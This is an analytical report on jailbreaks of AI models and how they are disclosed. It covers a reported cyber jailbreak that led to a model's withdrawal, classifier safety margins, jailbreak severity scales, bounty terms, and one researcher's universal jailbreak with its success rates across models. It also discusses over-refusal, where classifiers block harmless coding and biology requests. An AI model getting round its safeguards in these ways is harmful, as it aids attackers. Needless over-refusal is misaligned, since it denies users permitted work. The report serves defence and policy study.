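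Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who thinks export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear, consistent rules. He questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order covered only Anthropic.

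### The safety margin

Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique had got through only the outermost part of Fable's defences. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and calls two of them "dual use" because the same work can serve attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
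| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from some false positives |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier Claude model's. The open letter said that the model's refusals had become a joke among security workers on launch day.

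A simplified example shows how the margin limits a jailbreak. Suppose the classifier gives each request a danger score $s$ between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a threshold $\theta=0.2$, although truly harmful requests only begin at $h=0.6$. The margin is $h-\theta=0.4$. If a jailbreak makes every request look less dangerous by an amount $\delta$, a request gets through when

$$s-\delta\leq\theta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s\leq\theta+\delta.$$

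A jailbreak with $\delta=0.3$ lets through requests scoring up to 0.5, all of them harmless, while one with $\delta=0.5$ lets through requests scoring up to 0.7, including some harmful ones. Real jailbreaks do not lower every score equally, and a technique that barely affects most requests may work very well on a few dangerous ones.

By this reasoning, a successful jailbreak may be weak evidence that an attacker can reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June either fell inside the margin or involved ambiguous requests near it. That classification depends on a judgement about where harmful requests begin, and the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report is the hardest case to classify this way.

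### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour Amazon had reported. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not say that it did. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement confirms that the government was satisfied, but it does not confirm the 99% figure.

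The figure applies to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made, or how well the classifier worked against people who knew about the fix and changed their approach. Retraining stopped most variants in Peng and colleagues' experiments and may have done so here, but a success rate on the original technique cannot show whether it did.

The remaining cases, fewer than one in a hundred, could matter too. If the classifier misses them at random, an attacker can keep trying until monitoring catches the account. If it misses particular wordings, anyone who finds such a wording can keep using it.

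When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the repair may therefore have changed which Claude model does the work without making the result any safer. It could still prevent harm on harder tasks, where Fable would do better than Opus, but Amazon's report did not cover those.

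The repair's downside is more certain. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Even a tiny increase affects many people. Suppose users send ten million coding requests in a day, a thousand of them use the reported technique, and the classifier stops 990 of those. If it also flags one extra harmless request in every thousand, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, or about ten for each attempt it stops.

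*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and refusals on basic biology. Anthropic promised to improve the classifier over the following weeks. Moussouris wrote in July that "trigger-happy guardrails" were holding back defenders while attackers carried on. A repair that works as intended can still reduce security if it causes defenders to find fewer flaws.

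### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
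- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, once they know the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Assessors may raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance because the developer can't fix the problem quickly, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while one that produces a database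 attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. This helps to explain why adding the scores makes sense. The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much it helps each attacker multiplied by how many attacks it makes possible, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities:

$$\log(g\times b\times w\times d)=\log g+\log b+\log w+\log d.$$

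The one exception is when capability gain is zero. The assessor then stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Such a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, so it causes no extra harm, no matter how many people use it.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model that month, and the model finds the flaw when no other tool can. Attackers would gain a great deal, so these jailbreaks score as severe. In a third example, someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak scores CJS-0.

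A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall without a fix if another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards. Comparing against other models is a sensible way to measure the harm one jailbreak adds. But if every developer does this, all of them can rate a dangerous ability as harmless because attackers could get it elsewhere.

Under this scale, almost the whole dispute over Amazon's technique is about capability gain. According to Anthropic's findings, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. If the officials were right that it unlocked dangerous abilities, it would score above zero for capability gain, and it would also score highly for discoverability once newspapers had described it. The scale clarifies the disagreement, but settling it still requires an experiment like Mowshowitz's.

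### How publication changes the score

A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and 0 if it took months of specialist work or a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. Publishing a confidential jailbreak therefore raises its total score, as long as the capability gain is above zero, and may move it up a level. In terms of the publish-or-withhold inequality, the discoverability score roughly measures how many new attackers could use the technique.

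Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak privately may get a slower response than one who posts it online. This gives researchers an incentive to publish, and software researchers in the 1990s turned to full disclosure for a similar reason. Anthropic could reduce the problem by also scoring each private report as if the technique were about to become public, since an attacker might find it independently at any time.

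CNAS proposes four slightly different measures. "Diffusion" treats publishing a technique and publishing a finished prompt as separate steps, which matches the evidence that many would-be attackers need something they can copy. "Depth" scores whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long agentic task. The other two, universality and the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, are close to Anthropic's first two. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants on models from several companies and make the assessment themselves.

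### The Frontier Model Forum's rating system

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, proposed an industry-wide rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The proposed system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to Anthropic's first three measures. A rating that used only those three would stay the same when somebody published a jailbreak. This would remove the incentive to publish in order to get a faster response, but it would also hide a real increase in danger.

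Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, or Moonshot, which makes Kimi. A shared scale will do little to help SpaceXAI's and Moonshot's users unless the two companies adopt it too.

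Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose products it rates, and would prefer that an independent body run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets standards for software security. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI flaws and so has a stake in the question. But the June dispute supports the concern, because the most important score depended on tests that Anthropic ran on its own model.

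The same critic warns against repeating the mistakes of CVSS. For years the US government used CVSS scores to decide how quickly agencies had to patch a flaw. The scores did not reflect whether attackers were using the flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed, and research found that relying on them alone was no better than choosing flaws at random. The federal cybersecurity agency has replaced that approach. A jailbreak rating has the same limitation if it does not account for where the model is running. Getting past the safeguards of a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than getting past those of an agent that can change a company's live systems. Developers cannot know every setting, so their customers would have to adjust the ratings themselves, and few organisations did that with CVSS.

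### Reporting after June, and later models

The shutdown gave developers a strong reason to take even minor reports seriously. When Fable returned, Anthropic set up a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks on the bug bounty platform HackerOne and began building a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its fixes for independent testing and give officials earlier access to powerful new models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their release in July.

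The lesson for researchers was more mixed. Amazon's report led to a fix in less than three weeks, but when FAR.AI reported a serious universal jailbreak to one developer, the developer dismissed it as not on its roadmap. Most researchers cannot call senior officials as Amazon could. They might also hesitate to report a small problem if doing so could get a widely used product withdrawn for everyone, and a company that fears a shutdown has less reason to invite outside testing or publish the results. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

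The evidence on whether the technical fix lasted is indirect. FAR.AI's July test was not designed to detect narrow techniques like Amazon's, and Anthropic used automated attacks to find that the next version, Fable 5.1, was about as robust as Fable 5. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for flaws in source code, so it now does on request at least part of what led to the June shutdown. Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get Fable 5 to look for such flaws.

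Fable 5.1 still prohibited writing working exploits, so that restriction is the part of the repair worth testing in Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It is still unclear whether the restriction held. To find out, testers would need to try Amazon's technique and new variants of it on unpatched flaws that weaker models cannot exploit, and count how many harmless repair jobs the safeguards block in those tests.

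## How researchers report jailbreaks, and what stops them

US officials acted on Amazon's report about Claude Fable 5 within a day. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak can usually report it only through a web form or an email address, and the channels that pay require researchers to promise confidentiality.

### One jailbreak and several developers

On 9 September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, the MATS research manager who later wrote about disclosure with Gleave, began to wonder whether someone could misuse a prompt in research software he was planning to release. In two or three hours he turned the prompt into a universal jailbreak for one model, and about three days later he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time. If he had released the software without checking, he would have accidentally published most of a powerful jailbreak.

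He started telling developers that month, but no single channel covered all the companies affected. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) was due to begin testing on 16 September and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its questions. It was open by application and invitation, covered only GPT-5, and required participants to keep every prompt, answer and finding confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may tell another developer about a jailbreak that also works on its models.

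In October Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's address for reporting problems with its models. He attached screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, with the dangerous details hidden. He received only an automated reply. With other companies he used both formal channels and personal contacts. He and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, which most researchers cannot do.

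By the time Barton-Cooper published an account of the jailbreak in 2026, some developers had fixed the flaw and others had released new models without addressing it. He had tried it on 23 models with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, counting an answer as a success only if an automated grader gave it a perfect score. These are some of the success rates with the models' extended reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum:

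| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 34.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% | Kimi K3: 20.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2: 98.3% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 99.4% |

Most of these improvements are hard to credit to his reports. Anthropic had deployed its classifiers four months before he found the jailbreak, and had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet even earlier. Google's rate fell step by step over several models, which could come from better safety training in general.

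Test results for SpaceXAI's models suggest more strongly that a report led to a repair. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when Barton-Cooper first tried it in the autumn of 2025, but in later tests it gave full answers to only 11% of the requests. The change was not due to a new generation of model, so SpaceXAI had probably strengthened Grok 4's safeguards after release. It has not confirmed that it did so because of his email.

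The jailbreak worked on the newer Grok 4.5 once in 179 requests with reasoning on, and never with reasoning set to the minimum. But whatever SpaceXAI changed, FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that hundreds of similar jailbreaks still work.

Barton-Cooper published the success rates and a general description but withheld the prompt. He had given it to the affected developers he could reach, and he offered a fuller version to others and to government AI institutes on request. He worried that even a list of the weakest models might help attackers choose a target. He also thought it wrong that an independent researcher had to settle such questions alone.

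### The channels open to researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned a temporary contest into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The rules can exclude jailbreaks that would still be useful to an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the contest it replaced, required a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. A prompt that got only four answers, or that triggered moderation, could earn only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

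Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also requires an application and a confidentiality agreement. Participants may say that the programme exists, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave).

Anthropic's terms for cyberattack jailbreaks are much looser. Anyone can submit a report to the HackerOne programme that Anthropic opened after Fable 5 was withdrawn, but the programme pays nothing.

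| Programme | Who can take part | What they may publish | Whether they may tell other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Nothing about their findings | Unclear |
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | No jailbreak without consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | Findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic | Yes |

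A researcher therefore has to choose between being paid and being free to talk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's two programmes differ because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since the government had just shut down a model over its cyber abilities. The timing supports them. Stricter rules in biology also have a safety justification, because a leaked recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous long after the developer has fixed the model. But that justifies keeping only the prompts and answers secret, not the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak or how long Anthropic took to fix it.

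Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This holds for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons but is too strong for biological ones. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, and researchers can use it without applying to join a bounty. By May 2025, Anthropic had also begun accepting reports of such jailbreaks that people found on social media and public forums.

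A reporting channel is of little use if nobody responds. ClawdBytes' *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) relays one researcher's complaint that messages to Anthropic's address for model safety reports got no reply in 94 days, and that the company's only two answers were templates treating the findings as feedback. This is one side of a dispute, and the finding may not have deserved a fuller response. Anthropic could settle such complaints by publishing how many reports it receives and how long it takes to answer them.

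Anthropic follows more open rules for ordinary software flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, though a patch or a compelling security reason can change the date. Anthropic's biology bounty has no such date. Jailbreaks are harder to fix completely than software flaws, which would justify a longer delay but not an indefinite one.

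### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes, where they have them. The programmes cover traditional security problems, such as a way into another user's account. Google's reason, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that fixing problems with a model's answers "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google asks people to report these problems with the tools inside its products.

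Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the complaint. A separate form for legal problems carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Both are built for complaints about a single answer, so a researcher cannot use them to explain that one method gets dangerous answers to almost any question.

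They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples, as Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier did. Anthropic also repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

Google is right that blocking one family of jailbreaks does not stop people from inventing another, which is the harder part of the problem. At least some of Google's fixes to Gemini 2.5 Pro also seem to have been lost in Gemini 3 Pro.

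Still, slow repairs are a poor reason to refuse reports. Google can add a filter for a particular jailbreak now and improve the model's training later, and it needs the report for both. Even if it could do neither, knowing the technique would help it spot accounts that use it. The success rate of Barton-Cooper's jailbreak fell from one Gemini model to the next, which is consistent with Google's description of long-term work. But the jailbreak, discovered in September 2025, still worked on about a third of his requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

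### When to publish

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker, is the best-known advocate of publishing jailbreaks at once. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, Pliny became famous for writing universal jailbreaks and giving away the templates. Pliny is a leading member of BT6, a group of 28 hackers who turn down work if they cannot publish the data. Pliny stayed out of a $30,000 Anthropic bounty after complaining about software bugs, faulty judging and changing goals, and asking Anthropic to make the data public. However, in VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny reported that model providers had been impressed and mentioned doing some paid red-teaming.

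Pliny regards safeguards as security theatre, partly because open-weight models are never far behind closed ones. Publishing a jailbreak immediately gives every defender the same information and stops a company from hiding the failure. The argument about open-weight models is strongest for abilities those models already have. It is much weaker in the months before they catch up, when jailbreaking a leading model gives attackers abilities they cannot get elsewhere. Publishing a finished jailbreak template also gives unskilled attackers what they need.

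Publication does not always establish what happened, either. In June 2026 Pliny posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information about cyberattacks, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. The screenshots could not settle the dispute, and no independent body was available to judge it. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) blames Pliny's post for the government's decision to withdraw the model, but reporting by Axios and others traces that decision to Amazon's private report.

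Barton-Cooper and Gleave would rather wait for a fix before publishing, as software researchers usually do. Waiting protects users while the developer works on a fix, and publishing afterwards lets everyone learn from the mistake. But a developer may never fix the flaw. Nearly a year after Barton-Cooper's first reports, some companies still had not acted, so a strict rule of waiting for a fix would have silenced him indefinitely. He and Gleave therefore want researchers to be free to publish after a set period, even if the flaw is still there.

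At that point they would publish only an outline, leaving out the full prompts and harmful answers. Barton-Cooper did this himself. FAR.AI did the same with its leaderboard, as did Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic. An outline warns the public without giving attackers a prompt to paste into a chatbot. However, a skilled attacker may be able to rebuild the jailbreak from it, and readers cannot check the claims. Small developers who never received the private report also get less help than they would from the full prompt.

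The bounties' confidentiality agreements nearly forbid publication. They reduce the chance that a prompt leaks before the developer has fixed the model, and the prize money may attract people who would otherwise sell a jailbreak on the black market, a danger Anthropic has described. But the agreements also keep the jailbreak from other developers who need to fix it, and they hide how often safeguards fail. Some skilled people refuse to sign. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would accept such terms for telling an organisation about its own faults, possibly without being paid. Others object that a participant whose report OpenAI rejects cannot appeal and still cannot discuss the report.

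*Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, an informal essay, proposes publishing test results while letting testers hide their techniques from the developer. It argues that a company with far greater resources can patch every example it sees and appear to be in control, even if its methods are fundamentally inadequate. Researchers keep test questions out of a model's training data for a similar reason. Permanently hiding techniques from the developer would be dangerous, because it could not repair a jailbreak that someone else might find. A tester could avoid that by recording the result with an independent body before giving the developer the technique.

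### Protecting people who test in good faith

Asking a model for dangerous material usually breaks the developer's terms of use, even if the person only wants to report the answer. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, which is known as a safe harbour. But companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this protection may not cover jailbreaks.

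Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers extend safe harbours to people who report flaws in AI models. They also proposed standard report forms, rules of conduct for testers, and a shared system for sending a report to everyone affected. The UK AI Security Institute has examined how far disclosure programmes from software security could work for AI safeguards.

A safe harbour cannot rely on what users say about themselves, because state-backed hackers have already posed as security researchers to get help from Gemini. Developers would need to register testers or check who they are, and too much checking would drive away the independent testers the scheme is meant to protect. A promise from one company also does not bind the police or other companies. A safe harbour would not have got Barton-Cooper an answer from SpaceXAI, which had not threatened him with legal action.

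*Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public* proposes that a developer publicly commit to blocking something harmless, such as stories about Victorian England. Testers could then show that the safeguards fail by getting the model to write one, without producing or publishing dangerous text. The essay acknowledges that a company could add a special filter for the harmless topic and leave the real dangers as poorly protected as before. A commenter objected that the scheme would also divert effort from real threats. A harmless target might still be good enough for checking that a reporting channel works.

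Legal risk may also discourage companies from acknowledging reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of a known danger could later help someone sue it for negligence. They have no direct evidence that this explains any particular silence, and a small or disorganised safety team would explain it equally well. They do show that companies care about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of a bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. If courts treated an ignored report as stronger evidence of negligence than an acknowledged one, companies would instead have a legal reason to acknowledge reports.

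### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a fixed delay, it would help the researcher publish and pay a reward from a fund provided by the developers.

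Part of this already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT's coordination process. It gives people a place to send reports but cannot make developers take part. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its member companies to share information about vulnerabilities, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much members use the arrangement.

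A little arithmetic shows where a clearinghouse could help. Suppose developer $i$ hears about a jailbreak after $d_i$ days and then needs $r_i$ days to repair its model. Attackers can use the jailbreak on at least one model for

$$T=\max_i\,(d_i+r_i)$$

days. If three companies each need ten days for the repair, but one of them hears about the jailbreak only after 90 days because the finder signed a confidentiality agreement, $T$ is 100 days. A clearinghouse that told all three on the second day would reduce it to 12. If one company took 90 days over its repair, however, $T$ would still be 92. Quicker notice helps with companies that are willing to act but has little effect on those that are not.

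For unwilling companies, the useful part of the plan is publishing how long each one takes to fix its flaws. Customers and regulators could then compare them, which would give slow companies a reason to improve. But an average of completed repairs could mislead. If Developer A repairs five of ten reported flaws in ten days each and ignores the rest, while Developer B repairs all ten in 20 days each, A would look twice as fast. A clearinghouse should also publish the share of flaws still open after 30 and 90 days, and should count a flaw as fixed only after a tester has tried new variants of the attack and none has worked. Otherwise a developer could improve its figures by blocking only the exact prompt in each report.

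A clearinghouse would be risky because it would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose checking the identity of people who submit reports, but a break-in or a leak by an employee may be the greater danger. Deleting full prompts once every affected developer has a copy would reduce the damage from either.

### Whether any of this speeds up repairs

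There is no direct evidence yet that safe harbours, FLARE-AI or a clearinghouse make developers repair jailbreaks faster. The closest data come from 0DIN, which re-ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, although the model's withdrawal cut that last test short. Known jailbreaks were becoming less effective, but Anthropic had also given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin, which would have blocked many of them whether or not anyone had reported them.

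Individual cases suggest that developers act fastest on a report when they already have a relationship with the sender or fear the consequences of ignoring it. CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent and Amazon's on Fable 5 both led to quick repairs, while publicity alone did much less to get the ChatGPT jailbreaks of 2023 fixed. Publishing software flaws did make vendors fix them faster, but those vendors could usually remove a flaw completely.

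A clearinghouse could measure the effect of deadline length by randomly assigning jailbreaks of similar severity to a 30-day or a 90-day deadline. If the shorter deadline led to faster repairs that also stopped new variants, it would be worth the extra risk of publishing before some developers had finished their repairs. If it led only to faster blocks on the reported prompts, the 90-day deadline would be safer.
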